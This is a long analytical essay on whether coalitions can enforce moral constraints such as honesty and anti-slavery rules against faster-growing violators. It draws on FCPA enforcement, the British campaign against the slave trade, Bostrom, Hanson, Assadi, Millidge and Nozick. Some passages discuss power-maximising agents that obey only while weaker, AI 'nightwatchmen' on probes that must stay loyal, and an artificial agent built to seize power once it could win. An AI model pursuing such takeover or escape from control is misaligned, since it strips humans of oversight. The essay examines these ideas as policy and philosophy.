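On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in most new FCPA cases. *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (White House, 2025) gives much the same reason that American companies had given decades earlier. It claims that excessive enforcement against Americans for "routine business practices in other nations" harms the country's competitiveness and therefore its security, which depends partly on winning access to critical minerals and deep-water ports. The order doesn't mention the convention, which the United States had promoted to reduce that disadvantage.

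The pause was meant to last 180 days, but the Justice Department ended it after four months with new instructions to prosecutors. The department's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025) give priority to bribery that helps drug cartels, harms identifiable American companies, threatens national security or involves serious and deliberate misconduct. The department denies that it will choose targets by nationality. Even so, prosecutors now have less reason to pursue a bribe that hurts only a Brazilian competitor or the citizens of a poor country than one that makes an American firm lose a contract.

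Enforcement continued in the second half of 2025, when the department settled with two companies, indicted a third and won two trials against individuals, according to the winter edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). One settlement, over bribes by an American insurer's subsidiary to officials at Indian state banks, didn't obviously fit the new priorities.

In October 2026, McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* found only one corporate enforcement action with a 2026 date on the Justice Department's website. It was against Scoular, an American company that had used customs brokers to pay more than $400,000 in bribes to Mexican officials. Some of the bribe money had benefited people linked to cartels. Scoular agreed to pay more than $10 million. The department also declined to prosecute a French medical device company that had reported itself, and it has tried to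 drop some well-known cases begun before 2025.

The Justice Department still charges individuals. On 30 October 2026 it announced that a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance company had pleaded guilty, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). The company had settled in 2012. On 16 November the department announced its first action under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a newer law against foreign officials who demand bribes, as WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) reports. That law fits current priorities because it punishes foreigners for demanding bribes from American companies.

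Other governments may take over some of the work. In *Anticorruption Enforcement And The FCPA*, Safwat (2026) describes foreign authorities as increasingly assertive in filling gaps left by American policy. The European Union has adopted a new anti-corruption directive, and in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, Kozlov (2026) sees a European commitment to uphold the rules even without the United States. In *A Year Later*, Nephew (2026) thinks the pause, staff cuts and reversals of sanctions have weakened American enforcement and leadership.

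Nobody can yet know how much the change has affected bribery itself. Scoular's bribes dated from 2013 to 2019, so cases that would show an increase after 2025 may not become public until the 2030s.

### Lead, losers and limits on abuse

Britain and the United States were far stronger than most of those they wanted to bind, but that was not enough. Britain could coerce Portugal and Brazil, but the slave trade survived under the flags and in the markets of countries Britain was afraid to fight. The United States could reach any firm that needed its financial markets, but bribery grew among firms that its allies' new laws didn't cover. Success seems to depend on whether the enforcer can reach nearly all the places where a violator could go.

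The distribution of losses also helps explain why Britain persisted and the United States wavered. Britain's biggest losers were planters, who had perhaps 12 to 19 firm supporters in the Commons by 1833 and received £20 million when Parliament freed their slaves. The remaining losses were spread thinly across taxpayers and consumers, while the rule's supporters were numerous, organised and able to decide elections. Under the American bribery law, the losers are exporters with good access to government, and most of the people who gain from honest officials live abroad and can't vote in American elections. An enforcement coalition might do well to compensate its worst-hit members early, although most abolitionist leaders opposed paying slave owners anything.

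Little stopped either enforcer from using the rule for other purposes. Mixed courts gave Britain's treaty partners some protection, but Brazil lost it in 1845. After that, Britain was restrained mainly by its fear of the United States and France, and that fear did not protect weaker countries. Britain's West African naval bases had little commercial value at the time, but they later became useful in the European conquest of Africa. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) traces a new idea of intervention, and of "civilisational" action, to the fight against the slave trade.

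Courts can dismiss abusive prosecutions under the American law. In March 2026, the owner of the voting-machine company Smartmatic asked a court to dismiss bribery charges as vindictive and selective, according to the summer edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). But courts cannot make the government bring cases it would rather ignore, and peer review under the convention can only embarrass the government for not bringing them.

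This matters more the longer a rule has to last. An enforcer with a 2 per cent chance of giving up each year has a 30 per cent chance of continuing for sixty years, but only about one chance in 24,000 of continuing for five hundred. Britain didn't have to continue that long, because once Brazil and Cuba had closed their markets, slavers had few places left to sell people, and the Atlantic trade never recovered. Bribery has no such end point, because every new official and contract creates a new opportunity for it. The same would be true of deception, or of attacks by a power maximiser that obeyed only while it was weaker than the enforcer.

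The slave trade is also an unrepresentative case. Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it was the most expensive moral campaign they could find and possibly the most successful, and they count it as the only one that clearly meets their definition. To learn how often dominant enforcers succeed, one would also have to study the powerful states that considered such a campaign and declined, or quit after a few years, and many of those attempts have left little record. Two cases also can't separate the effect of a strong navy from that of a closely divided Parliament. In neither case did the violators threaten to overtake the enforcer by breaking the rule. Slavers and bribers wanted money, and Cuba could not have used its sugar profits to conquer Britain.

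## Arguments that only a single world power could stop selection

The slavers and bribers in the last two cases were never likely to overtake Britain or the United States. Over a much longer contest, however, violators that grow faster might overtake any power that obeys the constraints, and some writers doubt that anything short of a single world power could prevent this. The best-known argument for this view is in *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004).

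### How selection returns one level up

Bostrom worries more about losing the things that make life worth living than about lying or aggression. He imagines an economy of uploads, which are human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly. Some uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, or work without ever stopping, so they earn more and make more copies. The uploads he calls eudaemonic agents, which keep time for friendship, music and philosophy, fall behind. In his worst case, the winners are not conscious, so nobody is left to enjoy the wealth they produce.

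He doesn't predict this outcome. He argues that if competition leads there by default, people have only two ways to avoid it.

One way to try to stop selection is to keep maximisers, agents that put everything into growth and copying, from ever arising. Error-correcting codes could make accidental copying mistakes extremely rare. But new kinds of agent can also appear when minds combine modules in new ways, enhance themselves or learn, and only a ban on all experiments could rule that out. Some people alive today would also copy themselves as often as they could if they were uploads, and Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them. He would still use prevention in particular cases, such as a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

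The alternative is to change which agents prosper, as laws and institutions already do. A society could tax outsourcing to modules and subsidise eudaemonic agents. It could leave most maximisers alone, since many would be useful, and act only against those that threatened to take over the resources eudaemonic agents live on. A free market probably wouldn't achieve this by itself, partly because people who want eudaemonic agents to survive would free-ride on one another's contributions.

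Suppose two powers each own half the world. In the first, eudaemonic agents hold half of its resources and grow at 2 per cent a year, while maximisers hold the other half and grow at 3 per cent. In the second, maximisers own everything. The first power taxes its maximisers 0.5 per cent of their holdings each year and gives the money to its eudaemonic agents, so both groups grow at 2.5 per cent.

| Policy | Eudaemonic share of the world after 500 years |
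|---|---|
| No tax anywhere | 0.3% |
| Tax in the first power only | 4% |
| Tax in both powers, shared worldwide | 25% |

The tax lets the eudaemonic agents in the first power keep their half indefinitely. But the power as a whole grows more slowly than its neighbour, and its share of the world falls to 8 per cent. That share would fall faster if its maximisers moved to the neighbouring power to avoid the tax. When the tax covers everyone, all agents grow at 2.75 per cent and their shares stay the same.

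Bostrom concludes that selection between agents is replaced by selection between powers, unless one power has no outside competitors. He adds that powers that expect rivals to overtake them may drop their eudaemonic policies before that happens. The same reasoning applies to a country that subsidises honest firms, if honesty slows growth as leisure does in the example.

### Whether there has to be one decision-maker

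Bostrom calls a power without outside competitors a singleton. According to *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of leading states.

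Bostrom would count even a moral code as a singleton if everyone followed it and it were detailed enough to coordinate how the whole world behaves. Such a code could become universal if its followers treated one another better than they treated everyone else. Once there were enough followers, and they could monitor compliance well enough, outsiders would do better by adopting the code, so it would spread until it covered everyone.

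An enforcement coalition that bound everyone would therefore also be a singleton. This makes his conclusion easier to accept but less informative. It doesn't show that the world needs a government, or help decide whether two hundred states could stop selection as well as one could.

The absence of outside competitors also does not imply a single decision-maker. Several independent powers could agree to punish deception wherever it occurred and compete freely in everything else. Their coalition would not control taxation or territory, so it would not meet Bostrom's definition, but it could still remove the competitive disadvantage of honesty. Constrained agents need less from a coalition than eudaemonic ones do, because they don't have to stop selection for hard work or clever engineering.

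But a coalition this narrow might not last. As in the models of joint punishment, members that leave the punishing to others would grow faster, and over centuries they would come to make up most of the coalition. To prevent this, the coalition would have to make every member contribute its share, which is a form of taxation. If it also had to stop violators from settling new territory, it would come close to having both powers Bostrom lists.

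Provinces, officials and companies can still compete inside a world state, and the ones that break its rules may prosper, so getting rid of outside competitors does not put one decision-maker in control. Bostrom accepts this, and says a singleton would have to regulate its internal affairs to prevent any challenge to its constitution.

Bostrom also considers a world in which nobody creates a singleton on purpose. Agents fight over resources in shifting alliances, and advanced ones may be able to bind themselves permanently and verifiably to one side. Coalitions would then bargain for the support of uncommitted agents, and eudaemonic agents that joined the eventual winner would be permanently safe because their allies could not turn on them. Such commitments would remove the distrust that held the three-member junta together in the earlier model. Bostrom calls this route a costly and risky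 detour because it still leads to a singleton, but only after a war. It also would not protect agents that joined the losing side.

### Assadi's three conditions

Guive Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from a given area, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over land. An evolutionary future need not be bad, and its inhabitants may well approve of it. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explains that the definition depends on whether anyone chose that future beforehand.

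He lists three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government able to ban advantageous but unwanted practices. States might form this government voluntarily, or one state might conquer the rest. Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1 per cent to 15 per cent during the industrial revolution, and a similar jump today could take a country from 15 per cent to 95 per cent. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a million years of such rule would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life.

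The second condition is multilateral coordination strong enough to stop such practices without a world government. The boundary between the first two conditions is vague. For example, Assadi is unsure whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s was one state or several. The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

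If the world is certain to have an evolutionary future when all three are missing, the chance of one has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

With invented chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the bound is 0.15. It is a lower bound because each condition only makes choice possible, and a world government might choose not to act or might not understand the long-run effects of its actions.

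The figure of 0.15 depends on the assumption that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. A one in five chance that something else would prevent it lowers the figure to 0.12. The calculation also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. If that chance were 10 per cent, it would lower 0.15 to 0.135.

The second and third numbers are easy to get wrong because they are conditional. Someone might give strong coordination even odds overall, but think that if no world government ever formed, states probably can't check on each other. Their second number should then be higher than 0.5, and if it is 0.8, the bound rises to 0.24. To get the bound below 1 per cent, they would have to be about 80 per cent confident in each condition even after learning that the earlier ones had failed.

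Bostrom's term "singleton" covers both world government and strong coordination. With the same invented numbers, the chance of having neither is 0.30. If only a singleton can stop selection, the chance that nothing stops it is also 0.30. Assadi gets 0.15 only because he thinks defence might work instead.

The last two centuries are a poor guide to any of these numbers. Economies have grown faster than populations, so most people can afford to do things that bring no competitive advantage. Technology has also changed too fast for selection to favour any one way of life for long. Assadi points out that both conditions may end if growth and invention slow.

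### Commitment, copying and inspection

More advanced agents might enforce treaties more easily than states do. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke an agreement, and Assadi suggests that cryptography might one day make such deposits safe without a court. Rivals could also build "treaty bots", machines designed to enforce an agreement whatever their makers later wanted.

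A rival may sabotage a machine it helps to build. In a 2015 contest that Assadi describes, programmers had to write nuclear warhead-checking code that gave false results but looked correct to expert readers. The winning entry could identify an object as a warhead when the object held only a tiny amount of nuclear material, so a country could have used the code to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

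Some AI researchers expect advanced systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this because, if those systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may reveal little about what they will do, even to themselves. However, cryptographic methods may let an agent prove one fact without revealing anything else, which would reduce the risk that an inspection helps an attacker.

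Copying could also help a government keep its aims from one successor to the next, since an upload can check that a copy is identical before running it. The copy will change as it learns, however, and those changes are harder to control. Bostrom proposes "safety pacts" for this. Before changing itself, an agent authorizes a trusted overseer, perhaps its own copy, to reverse any change that its earlier self would have rejected. But an overseer with the same blind spots as the agent may miss the same mistakes, and one that reverses too many changes will prevent the agent from learning.

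### Enforcement between the stars

A coalition that settled other star systems would have to enforce its rules over distances that no government has faced. If a colony a thousand light years away broke a rule, news of it would take a thousand years to arrive, and a response would take at least another thousand.

Bostrom suggests sending only colonists that want to obey the basic law and want their descendants to obey it too. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers a related proposal, that every colonising probe carry a superintelligent AI to stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. The AI could act at once and leave the colony free in other respects. But it would have to stay loyal and remain stronger than a colony that kept inventing things, possibly in secret, while any improvements from home arrived centuries late.

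In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that if even one colony permanently escaped control, its descendants could spread without limit and undo every earlier success. To guard against this, Bostrom would raise safety standards as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero.

The overall risk depends on how quickly the chance of failure falls from one generation of colonies to the next. Suppose there is one colony at first and each generation founds twice as many as the one before, reaching about a billion after thirty generations. The first colony has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong. If the chance for each new colony halves every generation, the probability of at least one failure is about 26 per cent, because the number of colonies doubles just as quickly. If that chance falls by three quarters every generation, the probability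 of at least one failure is 2 per cent. Each colony's chance of failure has to fall faster than the number of colonies grows, and the failures must not share a cause, such as a flaw in every nightwatchman.

A cautious coalition might delay settling space. Bostrom thinks a singleton could postpone wide settlement until it had the means to keep itself stable. Hanson expects a world government to be tempted to ban settlement altogether, which would preserve the rule at home but give up everything beyond it. In *Our Likely Future Filter* he calls permanently constraining expeditions "crazy hard", and he describes a world government so entrenched that it never lets any expedition leave.

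Other civilisations would be a problem even for a coalition that never lost a colony, because after a million years of suppressing its fastest-growing members, it might meet a rival that had not suppressed its own. By Bostrom's definition, a government of all humanity is not a singleton if aliens are within reach. Assadi sets aliens aside to keep his paper manageable, but acknowledges in a note that the same problem returns whenever two civilisations meet. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson gives this as a reason not to hold values fixed at all, since doing so works only until an expanding alien civilisation arrives.

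### Why a secure defence might be enough

If every group could defend what it owned against any attacker, constrained agents would not need to stop anyone else from growing. The Andaman Islanders kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years partly because farmers couldn't reach them. Assadi notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually isolate groups of galaxies in a similar way, but not for tens of billions of years.

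Space also limits how long a difference in growth rates can compound. Bostrom points out that even expansion at the speed of light adds resources far more slowly than exponential growth would. Once every nearby system has an owner, competitors mainly race to reach more distant ones first.

A very small difference in speed could decide that contest. If one expedition travels at 98 per cent of the speed of light and another at 99, the faster one reaches a star a thousand light years away about ten years earlier. If early arrivals can defend what they find, the faster side gets nearly all the distant systems. A competitor whose moral constraints slowed its probes even slightly would therefore lose most of those systems, but refusing to enslave anyone might not slow a probe at all.

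Assadi describes how a group whose values put it at a competitive disadvantage could survive by competing as hard as anyone else at first and living by those values only once its rivals could no longer harm it. Eudaemonic agents could do this by putting off leisure. Agents with a side constraint such as honesty have less scope to delay, because they can't lie now and be honest later. They could save more to make up for what honesty loses them, but they couldn't save more than a power maximiser, which already saves everything.

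A secure defence would protect violators just as well. If a power enslaved its own population, nobody outside could stop it. Defence may therefore make enforcement unnecessary for agents that only want to follow the rule themselves, but not for agents that want the practice to end.

### Whether competition produces good values anyway

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, questions whether competition destroys values. In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he uses plankton as a counterexample. Plankton live near the limit of what their environment can support and all need much the same things, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Millidge compares this to weaker parties joining forces against whoever is winning.

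He thinks human kindness has a similar origin. People who cooperated beat people who fought alone, and friendship, anger at cheats and eventually moral codes helped hold their groups together. AI systems under the same pressures might develop something similar. They might even cooperate better than people, since they could exchange thoughts directly, remember every betrayal and perhaps read one another's minds.

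Millidge says his argument holds only if agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and have something to gain from trade. They must also be unable to work out the best moment to betray each partner. He describes "Thou shalt not steal" as a simple summary of the fact that thieves usually suffer for stealing, and an agent that could calculate the exceptions would not need the rule.

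This makes his view less comforting for agents with side constraints. A side constraint forbids theft even when the thief would get away with it, and the competition he describes would favour agents that can tell when they would get away with it. The mechanism is also a form of joint punishment. He expects a world of decent AI systems to band together against a dangerous one, forming an enforcement coalition that nobody planned. Boyd and Richerson's models suggest that such a group could enforce a bad rule just as easily as a good one.

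In the discussion below the transcript, one commenter distinguishes caring about a friend from having learned that friendship is useful. People who had learned only that it is useful would drop the habit once it stopped helping them, just as they walk differently in high heels. Others doubt that cooperation among machines would include humans, and one points to how people have treated other animals. A commenter who appears to be Millidge accepts much of this, replying that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but does not always do so.

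He also grants that the eventual outcome may be a singleton, because minds that benefit from merging might keep merging until only one was left. Its values would at least have had to appeal to the minds that joined. But it might develop what he calls mind cancer, in which some of its parts start reproducing for themselves, so that selection returns inside it.

### Hanson's case against global governance

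Hanson (2021), in *Will World Government Rot?*, accepts that global governance has benefits, and lists wider trade, shared standards, climate protection and fewer wars. He also describes the familiar dangers that a government with no outside rivals can spend its energy on internal quarrels and favours, suppress dissent more easily, and cause a worldwide collapse if it fails.

Hanson himself adds that a world government might rot. Large software systems become so tangled that every change gets harder, until their owners throw them away and start again. Legal codes become tangled too, and old firms grow more slowly than young ones. Industries with very few firms innovate less than those with many competing firms. Hanson suspects that a world government would resemble an old firm more than a competitive industry, and it would have no younger rival to replace it.

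These analogies are only indirect evidence, and they don't all support the same conclusion. Hanson cites research finding that a firm's chance of dying does not depend on its age. In 2023 he added a study of ancient states, which is closer to the subject. It found that states became more vulnerable as they aged, but those states had neighbours and a world government would not. He ends with questions, including whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough.

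A competent world government worries him as well. He invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he admits that futarchy might make a world government workable. If that government's goal were to preserve itself and please its residents, it could block every rival while its population lived comfortably but shrank towards extinction. *Dangers of Competent Governance* argues more generally that societies have stayed adaptive partly because weak governments left so much to competition, and that a stronger government could do great good or great harm depending on its goals.

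Much of this applies to governing widely, which an enforcement coalition might not have to do. If it punished only conquest, enslavement and fraud, companies and cultures could still compete in every other way, and a failing one could lose out to a better one. But the coalition would need powerful means of detection to enforce even those few rules, and whoever controlled those means could use them for other purposes.

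Hanson also disagrees with Bostrom about what is worth saving. He expects descendants to have different values, and thinks a civilisation that froze today's values would be "clinging on to its legacy values" while its influence declined. People who share that attitude will see little reason to accept the burdens of enforcing constraints on everyone, but the prospect of evolved values won't reassure anyone who thinks slavery would still be wrong in a million years, even if every surviving culture practised it.

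## Whether moral constraints permit their own enforcement

People who think slavery would still be wrong in a million years know that they may not enslave anyone, but they still have to work out whether they may stop others from doing so. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats these as separate questions. A side constraint doesn't require its holder to minimise violations by others, so an agent can comply with it fully even if others violate it every day.

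Nozick describes an "ultraminimal state", which forbids all private force except immediate self-defence but protects only people who buy its policies. Its supporters care about rights above all, yet leave some people's rights unprotected. This would be inconsistent if they wanted to minimise violations, but it is coherent if they only refuse to violate rights themselves and think that forcing one person to pay for another's protection is a violation. Nozick later rejects their position for other reasons. An agent can likewise be consistent in refusing to lie while doing nothing about other people's lies.

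Sharing a constraint therefore gives agents neither a reason nor a right to enforce it. Concern for victims can give them a reason, since agents may pursue goals within their constraints, but it is harder to show that they have a right. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that anyone who is owed something may use force to get it. Nozick disagrees. In a rough version of one of his puzzle cases, Ann will promise to help Ben move house only if he first promises never to force her to. Once they exchange promises, she owes him the help, but he may not compel her to give it.

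Nozick holds that an association's only legitimate powers are the rights its members had as individuals and transferred to it. So if one honest trader has no right to fine a liar on another continent, a million honest traders acting together have no such right either.

### Four grounds and three targets

The usual grounds for enforcement are defence of victims, the liability of wrongdoers, fairness among those who bear a burden, and consent. How much each one justifies depends on the target, which could be a raider that enslaves its neighbours, a rival that harms no one but outgrows the coalition by ignoring a rule about rest that it never accepted, or a growing power that might attack one day but hasn't done anything yet.

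| Ground | Raider | Harmless rival | Power that has not acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of victims | Yes | No | Only if an attack is already under way |
| Liability | Yes, up to what it deserves | No | No |
| Fairness | Adds little | Disputed | No |
| Consent | Only if it signed | No | Only if it agreed to limits in advance |

The right to defend a victim does not depend on the violator's agreement. On this view, Britain needed no treaty to seize Brazilian slave ships, because the captives on board were victims whatever flag the ship flew. But defence justifies only the force needed to stop the attack, and the victim may object to the method. Nozick asks whether others may defend a follower of Gandhi by means the follower morally rejects, but he doesn't answer the question.

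Liability justifies punishment after the attack is over. John Locke thought that, without a government, anyone may punish a wrongdoer. Nozick finds this less strange than it sounds, because people who violate others' rights may forfeit some of their own. He has more trouble saying who should punish. Sadists might compete to be first, or the offender might arrange for a friend to punish him lightly. If everyone with a claim to punish has to act jointly, Nozick thinks the agency that most people have authorised has the best claim to act for them. That favours a broad coalition over a powerful state acting alone.

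The fairness argument comes from Hart and John Rawls. When people restrain themselves under a just scheme that benefits everyone, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Nozick replies with the example of a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system and assigns each resident a day to run it. One resident has enjoyed the occasional song through his window, but would rather have had no broadcasts than give up a day. Nozick thinks he owes the others nothing, because people can't create an obligation by giving someone benefits and then demanding something in return.

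This reply works well for an outsider that merely happens to live in a more honest world. It is weaker for an outsider that deliberately uses the coalition's courts or patrolled shipping lanes, and weaker still for a member that joined knowing that others would bear the burden of enforcement. Fairness may therefore justify penalising second-order free riding better than it justifies penalising outsiders.

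None of the four grounds gives a coalition much justification for restraining a harmless rival. Mack's *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) defends side constraints that forbid suppressing other people's choices even when doing so would serve the overall good. If that is right, a coalition may not hold back an agent merely because that agent is winning. Arneson's *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses Nozick of sliding from the claim that rights count "to some extent" to the claim that they count "entirely". If they count only to some extent, a large enough loss could outweigh the rival's right to be left alone. Nozick avoids saying whether one may break a constraint to prevent a catastrophe. A coalition that feared losing the whole future would be tempted to conclude that it may, but a violator with similar fears could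 use the same excuse.

### Stopping an agent before it acts

Coalitions will often worry about a rival that is harmless now because of what it might do once it is stronger. Under the usual doctrine, a country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, but not merely because the neighbour is getting stronger. Nozick argues that probability doesn't explain the difference. A 5 per cent chance that a growing neighbour will attack within ten years doesn't justify attacking it now. But if the neighbour had started the countdown on a device with a 5 per cent chance of conquering the country, the country could strike first.

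Nozick suggests that the test is whether the harm still depends on a further decision to do wrong. The country with the device has already made that decision, while the growing country may never make it. He accepts that others may therefore have to stand by while a rival becomes too strong for them to stop, which is hard for a coalition to accept when its rivals are growing faster than it is.

He leaves some room for restraining people whom we see as unable to decide against doing wrong, more like mechanisms already in motion. An artificial agent built to seize power as soon as it could win might fit this description better than any human. The builder would then have made the last wrong decision, and the coalition could treat the agent like the device with the countdown. But the coalition would have to know the agent's values very well, and anyone who wants to suppress a rival has a motive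 to describe it as unable to choose otherwise.

### Independents and compensation

Nozick thinks an enforcer may sometimes restrict people who haven't agreed to anything and might never harm anyone. In his story, people without a government hire protective agencies, and one agency, or a federation of them, becomes dominant. A few "independents" refuse to join and insist on punishing anyone who wrongs them, including the agency's clients.

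If someone who has not joined the dominant protection agency consults tea leaves to find out who robbed him, he puts innocent people at risk. The agency may forbid him to use such methods on its clients, and punish him if he does. Nozick grants that everyone has the same right to resist unreliable procedures. But only the dominant agency is strong enough to act on its own judgement of which procedures are unreliable, so in practice it gets a monopoly without claiming any special right.

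A ban like this also restricts independents who would never have punished the wrong person. Nozick therefore proposes a principle of compensation, under which people who forbid an action that might cause harm must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. He compares the independent to an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. The epileptic might have driven safely all his life, and without a car he may need taxis or a chauffeur, so the people the ban protects should help pay for these.

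The payment covers only disadvantages compared with a normal situation. A manufacturer who has to give up his most profitable process gets nothing if he has other profitable ones. The agency can compensate independents by protecting them in their disputes with its clients, free or at a reduced price. This is how, in Nozick's argument, an agency that serves its customers becomes a minimal state that protects everyone.

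The duty to compensate outsiders discourages unnecessary bans. Suppose a ban is worth 100 to a coalition's members and puts outsiders at a disadvantage of 60. The members can pay the 60 and still gain 40. If the disadvantage is 150, the ban is not worth having. Locking people up for what they are predicted to do would require so much compensation that Nozick imagines detention centres with resort hotels. He uses the example to show what supporters of preventive detention would have to pay for, not to recommend such centres.

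Compensation would help a power maximiser grow, just as rewards would. A coalition might argue that it owes little compensation, since an agent held to the same growth as everyone else isn't at a disadvantage compared with what is normal. But Nozick never worked out what counts as normal, and the coalition would be judging its own case.

Nozick holds that an agency's right to forbid something can be conditional on compensating the people it restricts. This is his answer to the objection that an agency with the right owes nothing, and that one without it should stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a deeper problem. In law, a property rule forbids overriding a right without the holder's consent, while a liability rule allows it if the holder is then compensated. Nozick needs the independents' rights to have only the weaker protection of a liability rule. But he bases side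 constraints on the idea that people are inviolable, and he concedes that a system of crossing people's boundaries and compensating them uses them as means. He returns to the stronger protection when he discusses property later in the book.

An enforcement coalition faces a serious problem if it may override an outsider's rights as long as it compensates the outsider. It then has to explain why a violator may not deceive the coalition's members as long as the violator compensates them.

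The argument also fails against independents whose methods are as reliable as the agency's. As the Encyclopedia entry points out, the agency can't honestly claim that its clients have a right against what these independents do. A second coalition with fair courts and a slightly different rule would be in the same position as the independents. So even if Nozick's argument works, it doesn't allow a dominant enforcer to suppress every other enforcer.

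### Kant's federation and Rawls's outlaw states

States that recognise no common authority resemble Nozick's independents. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant is stricter with individuals than Nozick is. He thinks that a person threatens his neighbours simply by not living under a common law with them, and that they may make him either join them under one or move away. But he doesn't think states may treat one another this way, because each already has its own legal order.

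Kant thinks reason favours a world republic, but since states won't accept one, he proposes a federation that they join freely to prevent war. It would have no power to coerce its members as a government coerces citizens. He also prefers separate states to a universal monarchy, because he expects laws to lose their force as a government's territory grows, leading to a "soulless despotism" that collapses into anarchy. He holds that states may not wage war to punish one another, since punishment requires a superior and no state is another's superior. His federation could therefore defend its members but do little that resembles joint punishment.

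Kant also rejects preventive attacks on growing powers. He argues that weaker states couldn't publicly announce a policy of attacking any neighbour that becomes frighteningly strong, because the neighbour would strike first or divide them. He takes this as a sign that the policy is unjust. The argument is less convincing when a coalition is already far stronger than the newcomer, since the coalition could announce the policy safely.

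In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) follows Kant in rejecting a world government, but allows more enforcement than Kant does. His "outlaw states" refuse to comply with reasonable rules between peoples, for example by going to war whenever it serves their interests. Other societies don't have to tolerate them. Whether or not an outlaw state accepts the rules, other societies may fight it in self-defence and may respond to human rights violations with sanctions or, in grave cases, intervention.

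Rawls prevents this from becoming a licence to impose liberal values by keeping the list of human rights short. The list includes freedom from slavery but not the right to democratic elections. He argues that liberal societies should tolerate an undemocratic society that consults its people, respects the rights on the list and leaves its neighbours alone.

In a footnote, he considers a developed society resembling the Aztecs, which threatens no outsiders but keeps slaves and sacrifices some of them. He sees an initial case for intervening, and would begin by telling the society that it can't join in cooperation with others until it respects human rights. This first step is much like expelling a member or withdrawing trade. The enslaved people are also victims, so the ground for intervening is their defence rather than the society's refusal to accept a rule. There is no similar ground for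 acting against a competitor that only works harder than everyone else.

### Punishing within the rules

Even if it has a right to punish, a coalition that may not deceive can't send undercover agents, set up fake companies to catch smugglers, or bluff about what it would do. If it isn't allowed to attack first, it might have to watch a violator finish preparing. In the earlier model, a coalition with weaker sanctions needs a larger share of all resources to hold its position. But the coalition gains some credibility because it never makes a threat it doesn't intend to carry out.

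A coalition may also believe that nobody should suffer more than they deserve. Nozick shows how this can defeat deterrence. Let p be the chance of catching an offender and G the gain from the offence. An offender who is caught loses the gain and also bears C (any further compensation to the victim), D (the distress of arrest and trial), E (the cost of catching and trying him) and R (the punishment he deserves). Deterrence looks unlikely if

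p × (C + D + E + R) < (1 − p) × G.

On the retributive theories he considers, R is the harm done multiplied by the offender's degree of responsibility, which is at most 1. Leaving aside C, D and E, suppose a fraud gains the offender 5 and does 5 of harm. A fully responsible offender then deserves a punishment of 5. If the coalition catches a quarter of frauds, the expected gain is 3.75 and the expected loss is 1.25. The punishment would have to exceed 15, three times what the offender deserves, for the expected loss to exceed the expected gain. The coalition could instead keep the punishment at 5 and catch more than half of all frauds, but that would require much better monitoring.

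Nozick adds that it is wrong to punish someone without being in the best feasible position to know he is guilty, even if he turns out to be. This makes it hard to justify punishing a suspected violator that refuses inspections. Broad sanctions raise a different problem, because an embargo meant to punish a government can starve people who have broken no rule.

### Constraints that lapse against violators

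Some rules allow people to answer a violation in kind. A belligerent reprisal is an otherwise illegal act that a state commits in war to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Traditionally, the enemy must have committed a serious violation, other remedies must have failed, and the reprisal must be proportionate and end once the enemy complies.

Reprisals can easily escalate. In October 1942 Germany shackled more than a thousand Allied prisoners, on the grounds that British raiders had tied up captured Germans. Britain and Canada shackled the same number of German prisoners, and Germany then shackled three times as many. Britain and Canada stopped in December, but Germany continued for almost another year. A 1929 convention had already banned reprisals against prisoners of war. A 1977 protocol extended the ban to attacks on civilians generally, though when Britain ratified it in 1998 it reserved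 a right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians.

A conditional constraint can remove a competitive handicap. In the earlier trading example, a trader whose only constraint is never to lie first can threaten to answer lies with lies, so a partner that lies once to earn 5 can expect only 2 in later rounds instead of 3. But this conditionality also makes mistakes more dangerous. If each of two parties has a 1 per cent chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, and neither can repair the damage, the rule has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting fifty years.

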